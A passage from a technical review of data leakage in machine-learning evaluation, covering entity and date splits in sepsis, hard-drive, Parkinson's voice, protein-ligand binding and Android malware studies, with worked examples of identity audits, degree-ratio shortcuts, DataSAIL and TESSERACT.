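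Hendel therefore repeated the controlled comparison, training only on records from the earliest 80% and testing only on later ones. Training on earlier records of the test entities still raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. The increase for drives was almost the same as the 0.045 found without a date cut.

Leaving a stretch of time between training and testing narrowed the gap somewhat, to 0.032 for mortgages and 0.019 for drives, where the range now included zero. But drives were still recognisable when the two records were three to six months apart, with an identity AUC of 1.000.

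Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels. In this task, every record of a drive that eventually fails counts as positive, including records from long before the failure. If a drive fails after the cut, its earlier records are labeled positive in the training data, although nobody could have known at the time that it would fail. Reproducing real use therefore requires limiting the training labels to outcomes known by the cut, as well as splitting the records by date.

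Holding out individual drives has a similar limitation, because drives are also grouped by model. In another comparison, Hendel kept the test drives out of training and varied only whether the training data included other drives of the same model. Including them raised the AUC by 0.105. A company that expects to buy new drive models would need to hold out whole drive models.

Date cuts aren't possible in Hendel's intensive-care data, which count time from each patient's admission and contain no calendar dates.

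### When knowing the patient gives no advantage

For hospitals that want to follow patients they already know, it makes sense to train on those patients' earlier records. Hendel tested this on the sepsis task by training only on hours whose outcome was already known when testing began. If testing begins at hour 30 of a patient's stay, the record from hour 18 can go into training, because by then the staff know whether sepsis began in the following 12 hours. The record from hour 19 is excluded because its 12 hours end at hour 31.

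Under this rule, having seen the patient in training gave the model no advantage. With values carried forward, the average gap was −0.007, compared with +0.151 when Hendel divided the hours at random. With raw values, it was −0.004, compared with +0.034. So patients can be almost perfectly recognisable without this inflating the score.

With a random division, hour 30 of a patient's record might be in the test set while hour 31, labelled "sepsis within 12 hours", is in the training data. If the values are carried forward, the two records can be nearly identical, and the model only has to copy the label. Under the stricter rule, every earlier hour is a negative example, because a patient whose sepsis had begun before hour 30 would have no later hours to test. A model that recognises the patient can then infer only that they hadn't developed sepsis so far.

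This limits the result, which applies to an event that ends the record when it first happens. Only 805 of the 1,305 test patients had any earlier hours that qualified for training. If events recur, a known patient's past could also include positive examples, and recognising the patient might then legitimately help prediction.

### A clock and a count as a baseline

Holding patients out removes the advantage of recognising them, but leaves the advantage of knowing how long they have been in hospital. Hendel measured this with models that received no clinical values at all, tested on new patients:

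| Inputs | AUC on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Hour of stay | 0.728 |
| Hour of stay and measurement counts | 0.761 |
| Hour of stay, measurement counts and raw clinical values | 0.779 |
| Measurement counts and raw clinical values, without the hour | 0.681 |

Heart rate, blood pressure and all the other clinical values together add only 0.018 to the score from the clock and the counts alone. Reporting 0.779 without this baseline could easily suggest that the model had learned to recognize the signs of sepsis.

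Both inputs are available at the bedside, so using them isn't leakage, and a model that uses them may still be helpful. But staff probably measure a patient more often when they are already worried, in which case the model's predictions partly reflect what staff already suspect. Its predictions could also get worse if the hospital changed its measurement routine. Testing on new patients or later dates would not reveal this dependence on the routine as long as the routine stayed the same.

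### The effect of date when patients are already held out

Hendel's comparisons vary the overlap of entities between training and test data while handling dates the same way. Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) do the opposite in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*. They predict whether doctors in a children's intensive care unit in Zurich will change a child's antibiotics during the next day. Each child's records always stay on one side of the split, and the test children are either chosen at random or the most recently admitted 20%.

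The effect of date varied with the type of change. For switches from a drip to medicine by another route, one neural network's AUC fell from 0.836 on randomly chosen children to 0.753 on later ones. For switches to an antibiotic that targets fewer kinds of bacteria, the same type of network scored 0.943 on randomly chosen children and 0.946 on later ones. All eight models did slightly better on later children for this second type of switch. Raehse and colleagues' results therefore don't support their claim that the later-date test consistently gives lower scores.

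The large drop is also uncertain. Switches away from the drip happen on about 1% of days, so a test set of 3,575 days contains only about 35 of them. The two versions also test different children, which could account for some of the difference. Roth's comparison of random and date splits gave similarly mixed results.

### The dispute over splitting by person

Medical researchers had argued about the effect of identity long before these measurements. In 2017, Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. The 28 papers that split the data at random by record had a median reported error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for those that split by person. The papers covered different diseases and people, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of identity, but it is in the expected direction. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers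 about equally often.

Little supported the objection that such records can still be independent draws by using voice recordings that people with Parkinson's disease had made at home. For one feature of the voice, the distribution of values differed from person to person, but successive recordings by the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. Little concluded that the dependence cited as the main reason for splitting by person was absent.

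This seems to confuse two kinds of dependence. If we already know that someone usually walks at 0.4 metres per second, one recording adds almost nothing to our prediction of the next. But we can predict the next recording almost exactly from one at 0.4 if we don't know who the person is. Little's correlation measures the first kind of dependence. The second matters for a model used on new patients, because their usual values aren't known in advance.

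Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, made the same distinction mathematically in his part of the paper by Little and colleagues. The expected error is an average over people if the model is for new people, but depends on who they are if the model will follow known people. Varoquaux agreed with Little that changing the split can measure a confound but can't remove it. He also warned against testing on one person at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable estimates, and recommended testing on 10% to 20% of the data.

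Saeb's team replied that splitting by record would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, because nose length helps to identify them, and asked for a chance to bet against any start-up that relied on such a split. They added that splitting by record is wrong even for following known patients, because a random split trains the model on records made after the ones it is tested on. Hendel's sepsis results support this, since the gap appeared when the hours were divided at random and vanished when the model trained only on past hours whose outcomes were already known. Saeb's team conceded that even a split by person can give results that are too optimistic, because researchers who have seen all the data may adjust their model to suit it.

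### Shuffling the diagnoses

Little had suggested that scores could also be lower under a split by person because removing whole people leaves too little variety to learn from. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) introduced a direct test of whether a model recognizes individual people.

Suppose a study has two recordings each of four sick and four healthy people. The researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the eight people, but give both recordings of a person the same new diagnosis. They then train a model on one recording of each person and test it on the other. The diagnoses are now meaningless, so the model can't do well by detecting the disease, but it can still recognise each person and repeat the diagnosis from training. If the AUC stays well above 0.5 over many shuffles, the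 model must be recognising people.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied this to phone recordings of 22 people's voices, half of them with Parkinson's disease. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The real diagnoses gave an AUC in the middle of the range for shuffled diagnoses, so the model had apparently learned little or nothing about the disease. On a finger-tapping test, also with 22 people, the AUC for the real diagnoses was near the top of the shuffled range, which suggests that the model had learned something about the disease as well as how to recognise people. In both tests, the models recognised people less well as the number of people grew.

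The researchers also found some signs of the problem Little had described, and suggested recruiting more people to fix it. But they concluded that this problem alone couldn't explain the gap between the two splits. Shuffled diagnoses contain no medical pattern, so the split by record can't have produced high scores by helping the model learn one.

The test works only if each person has a single diagnosis throughout, so it doesn't directly apply to the sepsis task, where the correct answer changes from hour to hour. Hendel's identity audit avoids this restriction because it doesn't use the outcome, but for the same reason it can't measure how much recognizing a person helps to predict the outcome.

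In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) predicted how severe each person's symptoms were from 5,875 recordings of 42 people, which appear to be the same home recordings that Little used. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, falls below zero if the model does worse than always guessing the average. It was 0.105 when they split the data by record and −0.037 when they split it by person, with nothing else changed.

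A more flexible type of model didn't close the gap, so the original model probably wasn't just too simple. Forty-two people may be too few to learn from, as Little's argument would suggest, but a score near zero would still be accurate for a model trained on those 42 people and used on somebody new. On another set of voice recordings, from 32 people, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that splitting by person lowered the AUC for detecting Parkinson's disease from 0.892 to 0.780, so some real signal seems to remain in those recordings.

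### Counting people instead of rows

Repeated records affect the uncertainty of a score as well as the score itself. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If the model is for new people, they count these as 30 independent observations. Recording the same 30 people for longer would add recordings but no information about how much people differ.

For an average such as accuracy, a standard formula gives the number of independent rows that would be equally informative:

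$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors on two rows from the same person. With 600 rows and 20 per person, a correlation of 1 gives 30 effective rows, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 57, and a correlation of 0.05 gives about 308. At a correlation of 0.5, a correct confidence interval is more than three times as wide as one that treats the rows as independent.

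The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a method called the bootstrap can account for it. The usual version draws rows from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) describes the version for repeated records, which draws patients instead of rows and keeps all of each patient's images. If the test set includes several unusual patients, the interval then reflects the chance of drawing more or fewer of them.

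*Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of detecting a chronic lung disease from the voices of 67 people, warns that drawing individual recordings instead of people would make the intervals too narrow. To compare two models, it scores both on the same randomly drawn people, so a lucky draw raises both scores and largely cancels out. Comparing two separate intervals would make the difference look much less certain than it is.

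Having too few entities can be a problem even when there are plenty of rows. Hendel's wind data cover only 20 turbines. The average identity AUC ranged from 0.747 to 0.948 depending on the random draw, so Hendel doesn't report a result for this dataset.

Drawing whole entities doesn't always change the result. Raehse's team compared the two kinds of bootstrap on a large public dataset from a Chinese children's hospital, and the intervals were nearly identical. In one of the cases where they visibly differed, the interval was 0.899 to 0.923 when the team drew whole hospital stays and 0.901 to 0.920 when they drew single days. The outcome is positive only on the day the treatment changes, so the model's errors on different days of one stay are probably only weakly correlated. By the formula, a small $\rho$ makes little difference unless each stay includes a great many days. However, the researchers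 had to run both versions to find this out.

Repeating cross-validation doesn't solve the problem either. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn, training a model on the rest, so the models share most of their training data and their scores aren't independent. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes the scores are independent, contained the true value only about 55% of the time. Most of Roth's datasets had no repeated entities, so intervals for repeated patients or drives could be even less reliable.

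## Protein and drug pairs: test pairs with two, one or no familiar members

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Laboratories can test only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so researchers train models to predict the rest. Each record in the data links a protein to a drug or another small molecule (a ligand), just as each event in an access log links a user to a file, and the same proteins and ligands appear in many records. The data also include pairs that don't bind, whereas an access log contains only the accesses that happened.

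### Scores for familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs by how many of their members appear in the training data. They worked mainly with pairs of proteins that bind each other. In class C1 both proteins appear in training, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. For a protein and a drug, C2 divides in two, because either the protein or the drug may be new. The four resulting classes are Facade's three cells plus C1, the familiar pairs that Google discards.

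Ordinary cross-validation tests almost only C1 pairs, in which both members also appear in training. In Park and Marcotte's yeast and human data, C1 pairs made up more than 99% of every randomly drawn test set. A protein is absent from training only if all of its pairs land in the test set. If a protein has five pairs and a fifth of the data goes to testing, then when one of its pairs is in the test set, the chance that the other four are too is $0.2^4$, or about 1 in 600.

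The pairs that biologists might want to predict are very different. The 21,946 human genes that code for proteins give about 241 million possible pairs, of which 19.2% are C1 (both proteins familiar), 49.2% are C2 (one familiar) and 31.6% are C3 (neither familiar). A protein counts as familiar here if it has a high-confidence interaction in HIPPIE, a collection of ten public databases. The shares imply that about 44% of human proteins were familiar, since 0.44 squared is roughly 0.19. They apply to human protein pairs at the time, not to pairs of proteins and drugs.

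Park and Marcotte tested seven prediction methods on each class. They attributed part of the difference between classes to proteins that appear mostly in binding pairs or mostly in non-binding ones, and built a second version of the data to suppress this pattern. Ding, Tang and Guo (2016), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, list AUCs on both versions for six of the methods. Their averages on the human data are:

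| Test pairs | Original data | Pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| C1: both proteins familiar | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| C2: one familiar | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| C3: neither familiar | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Weighting the original scores by the shares of the three classes gives an AUC of about 0.60 for all human pairs, far below the 0.74 from cross-validation. The 0.60 is only a rough estimate, because an AUC also compares pairs from different classes. Suppressing the pattern removed most of the advantage of familiar pairs and hardly changed the scores for new ones, so the methods had mainly learned which proteins tend to appear in binding pairs.

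Cross-validation was also a poor guide to which method was best. One method scored 0.85 in cross-validation and another scored 0.76, but they scored 0.58 and 0.59 on pairs in which both proteins were new.

More recent models show a similar drop. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (Dietrich, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.863 for predicting whether two drugs interact when the pairs were divided at random, and 0.639 when every test pair included at least one drug absent from training. Most of those test pairs still had one familiar member. With a fifth of the drugs held out, only about one in nine would have two new ones. The model also had 18% fewer pairs to train on, which may account for some of the drop.

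### Predicting links by counting

Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, studied the same shortcut in models that predict whether proteins and ligands bind. If we draw the data as a network, with a line for each tested pair, a molecule's degree is its number of lines. The degree ratio is the share of those lines that represent binding:

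$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

Here $k_i^+$ is the number of training pairs in which molecule $i$ binds, and $k_i^-$ is the number in which it doesn't. The ligand Ripk1-IN-7 has one binding pair and two non-binding pairs, so its ratio is 0.33. In the training data that Chatterjee and colleagues examined, 92% of the 10,416 ligands and 52% of the 1,391 proteins had only binding pairs or only non-binding pairs, so their ratios were exactly 0 or 1.

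To see how far counting can go, suppose that the training data contain these molecules, and that 40% of all training pairs bind:

| Molecule | Binding pairs | Non-binding pairs | Degree ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligand A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ligand B | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Protein P | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Protein Q | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

A model with no chemical information could average the ligand's ratio and the protein's ratio. It would give A and P a score of 0.825, A and Q 0.575, B and P 0.475, and B and Q 0.225. For a new protein, it could use the ligand's ratio alone, which gives 0.90 for A and 0.20 for B. If both molecules are new, it can use only the overall share of 40%, so it gives every pair the same score and its AUC is exactly 0.5.

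Chatterjee and colleagues built a more careful counting model that makes the same predictions for new molecules. They compared it with DeepPurpose, a deep learning system that receives the proteins' sequences and the ligands' chemical structures:

| Test pairs | AUC, DeepPurpose | AUC, counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, familiar ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

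The structures gave DeepPurpose an advantage only when both molecules were new, and that advantage was small and variable. The researchers also shuffled the structures and sequences among the molecules in the training set, while keeping each molecule's binding and non-binding pairs the same. DeepPurpose's AUC in cross-validation fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. A wrong structure can identify a molecule as well as the right one, so the model had apparently used structures mainly to tell molecules apart. The AUC of MolTrans, a model with a more elaborate description of molecules, fell from 0.95 on pairs of familiar molecules to 0.57 on pairs of new ones.

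Counting a molecule's known binding partners could help a laboratory that works only with familiar molecules, because some ligands bind many proteins. But the counts also depend on which pairs researchers happened to test, and they give no information about a molecule that nobody has tested.

Popularity can have the same effect in other networks. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) scored possible links between websites using only the number of links out of one site and into the other. The AUC was 0.976 when the non-links were random pairs of sites, but 0.550 when they closely matched the real links in popularity. Training on mismatched pairs gives Facade much of its protection against this effect, because lift discounts popularity.

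### Changing the non-binding examples

Chatterjee and colleagues' remedy, AI-Bind, gives every molecule in the training data both binding and non-binding examples. To find more non-binding pairs, they built a network of known binding pairs and counted the steps between each protein and ligand. A ligand is one step from a protein it binds. A three-step path leads from the ligand to one of its proteins, to another ligand of that protein, and then to another protein which that second ligand binds. Pairs more than seven steps apart bind, on average, too weakly to count as binding. The researchers labelled a random selection of pairs exactly seven steps apart as non-binding, then dropped any molecule that still lacked either binding or non-binding examples.

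AI-Bind also separates learning about molecules from learning about binding. Its best version describes molecules with two existing models, one trained on 19.9 million compounds and the other on 546,790 proteins, both without binding labels. These models treat chemical fragments, or short stretches of a protein, like words in a sentence, and learn which tend to occur together. A simple neural network then learns to predict binding from the resulting embeddings. A new ligand made of common fragments therefore has a useful description even if the binding data contain nothing similar.

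When both molecules were new, AI-Bind's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose, 0.61 for MolTrans and 0.50 for the model that only counted, all trained on the rebalanced data. DeepPurpose had scored 0.61 before the rebalancing, so the new negatives alone seem to have helped only a little, although the test pairs had changed too. On pairs with a familiar member, all the models, including the counting one, performed about equally well.

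The extra negatives are also guesses, since nobody has tested most of these pairs. The negatives in the test set included measured non-binding pairs and pairs at least eleven steps apart. The distant pairs may be easier to reject than those a laboratory would consider.

As a further check, the researchers simulated how tightly molecules bind to Covid-19-related proteins that were absent from training. In the simulations, 74 of the 84 top-ranked pairs met the threshold for binding, but the threshold was so lenient that more than half of the bottom-ranked pairs met it too. The difference in median energy is better evidence. The median was −7.65 kcal/mol for the top pairs and −3.0 kcal/mol for the bottom ones, where lower means tighter binding.

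de la Fuente, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more inductive world for drug repurposing approaches*, choose negatives differently. For each known binding pair, they keep the drug and replace the protein with one of fairly similar shape. Every drug then has as many non-binding pairs as binding ones, so its degree ratio is always one half, although the proteins' ratios can still vary. They exclude the most similar proteins, because these might bind the drug without anyone having tested them. Among the pairs they set aside was one that the model confidently predicted would bind, and a laboratory test confirmed that it did.

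### Models that can't score new molecules

Some models cannot score a new drug or protein. De la Fuente and colleagues call a model transductive if it has to process the whole network again whenever a molecule is added, and inductive if it can apply what it has already learned to the new molecule. Several of the transductive models use node2vec, which takes random walks through the network and gives similar embeddings to molecules that appear close together on those walks.

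Computing the embeddings before removing the test links can leak the answers, because the walks cross those links and pull the embeddings of the two linked molecules together. A classifier can then predict binding from their closeness. The equivalent in an access log would be adding Chloe to the roadmap's list of readers before scoring Chloe's first visit to it.

To show how much this could matter, de la Fuente and colleagues built a model from node2vec and a small neural network, with no biological information. On seven of eight datasets, its AUC was at least 0.98 when the test pairs came from the same dataset. On other datasets it was usually near 0.5. Leakage is one explanation for the drop. Another is that node2vec arranges each network's embeddings differently, so a classifier trained on one arrangement can't be expected to work on another. The same limitation makes the model useless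 for new molecules.

Changing the split doesn't always reveal the problem. On a dataset of enzymes, the transductive model DTi2Vec fell from 0.999 to 0.61 under a split that still allowed familiar drugs and proteins in testing. Another transductive model, DDR, showed no drop, probably because its features already contained information from the test set. Researchers have to remove a held-out molecule from everything they use to compute the features, as with the usernames in Facade's file histories.

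Inductive models can score new molecules, but not necessarily well. De la Fuente and colleagues tested two such models, MolTrans and GeNNius, on 741 binding pairs added in a later release of DrugBank, which is close to a test on later dates. MolTrans performed poorly. GeNNius found more than 75% of the pairs when its training data included at least one of the two molecules. Of ten pairs with neither molecule in the earlier DrugBank release, it found up to four. These figures need to be read alongside a false positive rate because they count only binding pairs, so a model that predicted binding for every pair would score 100%.

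### Near-copies on both sides

Even when a test molecule is correctly removed from the training data, a near-copy may remain. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, and chemists often make series of ligands that differ by only a few atoms. In a random split described in *Refnd* (2026), 1,494 test sequences were at least 80% identical to a training sequence, while 231 were at most 50% identical to any. A neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the correct values for the first group and 0.50 for the second.

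Holding out both protein and ligand identifiers reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. *KEPLA* (2025) still found similar proteins and ligands across such a split, and prediction errors rose further when the split also separated groups of similar molecules. According to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, removing near-copies between a standard training set and its benchmark substantially lowered the scores of leading models.

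DataSAIL, the splitting program mentioned in the first section, can keep similar molecules on the same side. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, measure the leakage of a split by adding up the similarity of every two molecules that it separates:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{\{x,x'\}} [\pi(x) \neq \pi(x')]\;\text{sim}(x,x')$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the side that molecule $x$ is on, and the square bracket is 1 if the two sides differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four proteins in two families of two, with a similarity of 0.9 within a family and 0.1 between families. Putting one family in training and the other in testing separates four pairs, each with a similarity of 0.1, so the leakage is 0.4. Splitting each family between training and testing separates two pairs with a similarity of 0.9 and two with 0.1, so the leakage is 2.0. An ordinary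 split by identifier does not distinguish between these options.

Finding the best split is hard for large datasets. A hundred proteins can be divided into equal halves in about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways. Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. DataSAIL therefore groups similar molecules first and then divides the groups. On one dataset of small molecules, about 50 groups were enough for a good split, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

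DataSAIL's two-sided splits also discard every pair with one member in the training set and the other in the test set. If 80% of the proteins and 80% of the ligands are independently assigned to training, the split discards 32% of the pairs.

Joeres and colleagues tested several models on a dataset of binding strengths that Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) prepared for *Leak Proof PDBBind*. All of them performed worst on DataSAIL's two-sided split, which limits the similarity of both proteins and ligands between training and test data. In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) also compared DataSAIL with splits that came with existing datasets. In the PLINDER dataset, a split by date had a scaled leakage of 0.368, compared with 0.025 for DataSAIL's two-sided split. A later date evidently doesn't guarantee that a molecule is unlike earlier ones. The comparison favours DataSAIL because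 the program minimises this leakage, though a split designed for another dataset, PINDER, did better than DataSAIL's.

The result also depends on how the program measures similarity and forms groups. *On the limitations of molecular representations* (2026) found that Butina clustering, a common way to group molecules, often puts nearly identical ones into different groups. Looser grouping separates fewer such pairs but creates large, mixed groups. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both the training and validation sets of a benchmark meant to keep them apart.

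Familiarity with the protein may matter more than familiarity with the drug. In *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026), changing the similarity between training and test proteins affected predictions much more than changing the similarity between ligands. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that MolTrans performed better on unseen types of drug than on unseen families of protein, a difference that a single score for "new pairs" would hide.

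Testing on new molecules is still not routine. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Drug-Target Binding Affinity Prediction* (2026) found that only three of the representative methods it reviewed reported such tests. For one of them, the chance of ranking two pairs in the right order of binding strength fell from 0.891 to 0.613 when both molecules were new. *CurvFlow-DTA* (2026) goes further than removing identifiers by holding out whole groups of similar drugs and proteins, and it scores 0.723 on the same measure when both groups are new.

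Joeres and colleagues warn that testing only on molecules unlike those in training gives overly pessimistic scores if the model will be used on molecules similar to the training ones. Wadoux and colleagues gave a similar warning about maps. But laboratories looking for new kinds of drug often discard candidates that resemble known ones, so the stricter test is appropriate for them.

### Near-copies in an access log

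An access log could contain a copy of the budget saved under another name, a database table that a program recreates every night with a new date in its name, or an employee's second account for administration. Google's formula for choosing held-out entities treats "budget" and "copy of budget" as unrelated, so with half of the files held out, it would hold out only one of the two about half the time.

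For Facade, two files are near-copies if the same people open them, whatever the files contain, and two employees are near-copies if they have the same colleagues. A company could measure the similarity of two files by dividing the number of people who have opened both by the number who have opened at least one. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have opened one file and only Ana and Ben have opened the other, the similarity is 2/3. DataSAIL accepts custom similarities, so it could keep similar files, or members of the same team, on the same side of the split between training and test data.

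Whether the company should do this depends on what it wants to know. Most new employees join existing teams, so holding out Chloe while keeping her teammates in training is a fairly realistic test. The model may have learned only that this team opens these files, but that is enough to judge Chloe's work. It wouldn't be enough for a department that arrives through a merger, just as Hendel's results for known drive models didn't fully carry over to new ones. To test the merger case, the company would have to hold out whole teams along with their files.

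Facade would probably do badly on such a test, because deleting a whole team's usernames would leave the team's members with few colleagues in their descriptions and its files with few readers. A department that joined through a merger would start with the same problem, because its employees' usernames would also be new to the model.

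## Android malware: training on the past and testing on the future

Malicious Android apps come in families of closely related programs, because their authors reuse code. A detector trained on one member of a family can often recognise the rest, much as a binding model can recognise a near-copy of a protein from its training data. New families also keep appearing, so a random split can train the detector on malware that appeared after the apps it is tested on.

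Researchers often test malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Suppose a dataset has 20 apps from a family that first appeared in March 2016. When the detector scores the earliest of these apps, its training data includes about 17 of the other 19, all released later. A detector in use when that first app came out could not have trained on any of them.

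Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test, which other malware researchers have since adopted:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each part of the test period, such as a month, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share among apps in actual use.

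They applied these rules to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They labeled an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three. In an extended version of the paper, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) continued the test to the end of 2018, with 259,230 apps in total.

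The Drebin detector lists an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, and gives each a weight. DeepDrebin feeds the same list to a neural network. MaMaDroid models which functions call which others. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and $R$ is recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). Malware makes up 10% of the apps throughout.

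| Split | Drebin, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | Drebin, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The drop from the first row to the last comes from both leakage in the random split and real changes in malware, so it doesn't show that the detectors relied on shortcuts.

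### Telling malware apart by its age

The middle row breaks the second rule. Researchers can easily do this by accident if they take malware from an old collection and download harmless apps today.

For example, suppose Android adds a new function in 2015, all the malware dates from 2014, and most of the harmless apps date from 2016. None of the malware can call the new function, so a model can learn to classify any app that calls it as harmless. If the test data have the same mismatch, this shortcut works there too, even if every test app is newer than every training app. In real use, new malware also calls the function, and the detector misses it.

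In the first study, the mismatch raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 and doubled MaMaDroid's. In the extended study, it lowered Drebin's from 0.47 to 0.30. Kan and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a rule based on age misclassifies apps if malware is the older class in training and the newer one in testing. A mismatch in dates can therefore make a score too low as well as too high.

A detector can also rely on where an app comes from. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, trained five detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. The F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.94 on test data split between the stores in the same way. When they swapped the stores, so that the malware came from Google Play, every score fell below 0.1. Flagging every app would have scored 0.18, so the detectors had learned to recognise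 the store.

Splitting the data by date would not expose a classifier that separates malware from harmless apps by recognizing where they were collected. One popular dataset that follows all three rules takes nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate archive, VirusShare. Drebin's score over time averaged 0.86 on that dataset and 0.70 on another whose classes had more similar sources. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed to the gap. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same store.

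### "Spatial" as the share of malware

Pendlebury and colleagues call a violation of the third rule "spatial bias". They use "spatial" to refer only to the proportions of malware and harmless apps, whereas a "spatial" split in the Facade paper holds out users and resources. A malware study can therefore be free of spatial bias in Pendlebury's sense without holding out any malware family.

The proportions matter because they change precision even when the detector stays the same. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of malware and 5% of harmless apps, and that we test it on 10,000 apps:

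| Share of malware | Malware flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 7,200 | 50 | 99% | 0.89 |

Recall, the false positive rate and the AUC are the same in every row. The AUC doesn't change because it compares one random malicious app with one random harmless app, however many there are of each.

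Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranging from 6% to about 19%, and settled on 10%. The developers of the detector MaMaDroid had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing are malware, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on such data under a random split and 0.96 under a correctly dated one, so the effect of time almost disappeared.

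The rule applies only to the test data, so engineers can change the share of malware in training. Pendlebury and colleagues chose this share by validating on the last four months of the training year, which kept the choice independent of the test period. They raised the share from 10% to 50% for MaMaDroid, and the detector's score over the two test years rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

### Measuring decay

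A single score for several years can hide a detector that works well at first and then fails. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score separately for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time (AUT):

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac12 s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score in month $k$, usually the F1, and $N$ is the number of months. The first and last months each count half. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.45 + 0.6 + 0.15)/2, or 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT, so the monthly scores are still needed alongside it.

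The extended study shows why. Over two years of testing, Pendlebury and colleagues had found that the neural network using Drebin's features held up best, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 for Drebin. Over four years, Kan and colleagues got 0.49 for DeepDrebin and 0.50 for Drebin. (They don't explain why 0.49 is so far above DeepDrebin's 0.36 in the first table.) The AUT for each year shows that the neural network was ahead only in the second:

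| Year of testing | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

For the first two years, recall fell while precision held steady, so the detectors missed more new malware but didn't raise many more false alarms. Performance declined unevenly. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in early 2017, rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, and dropped to 0.14 in the fourth.

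These figures describe a detector that nobody updates for four years. When Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the apps so far, the AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, not far below their random-split scores of 0.85 and 0.84. That required correct labels for about 201,000 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions, roughly 2,000 over the four years, raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.63. So the random split greatly overstates how well a detector works if nobody updates it, but much less so if it is retrained every month on all the apps.

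Decay also depends on what the detector examines. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, though over only ten weeks, and one for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. Google's insider-threat detector worked about as well on a simulated attack with year-old training data as with recent data.

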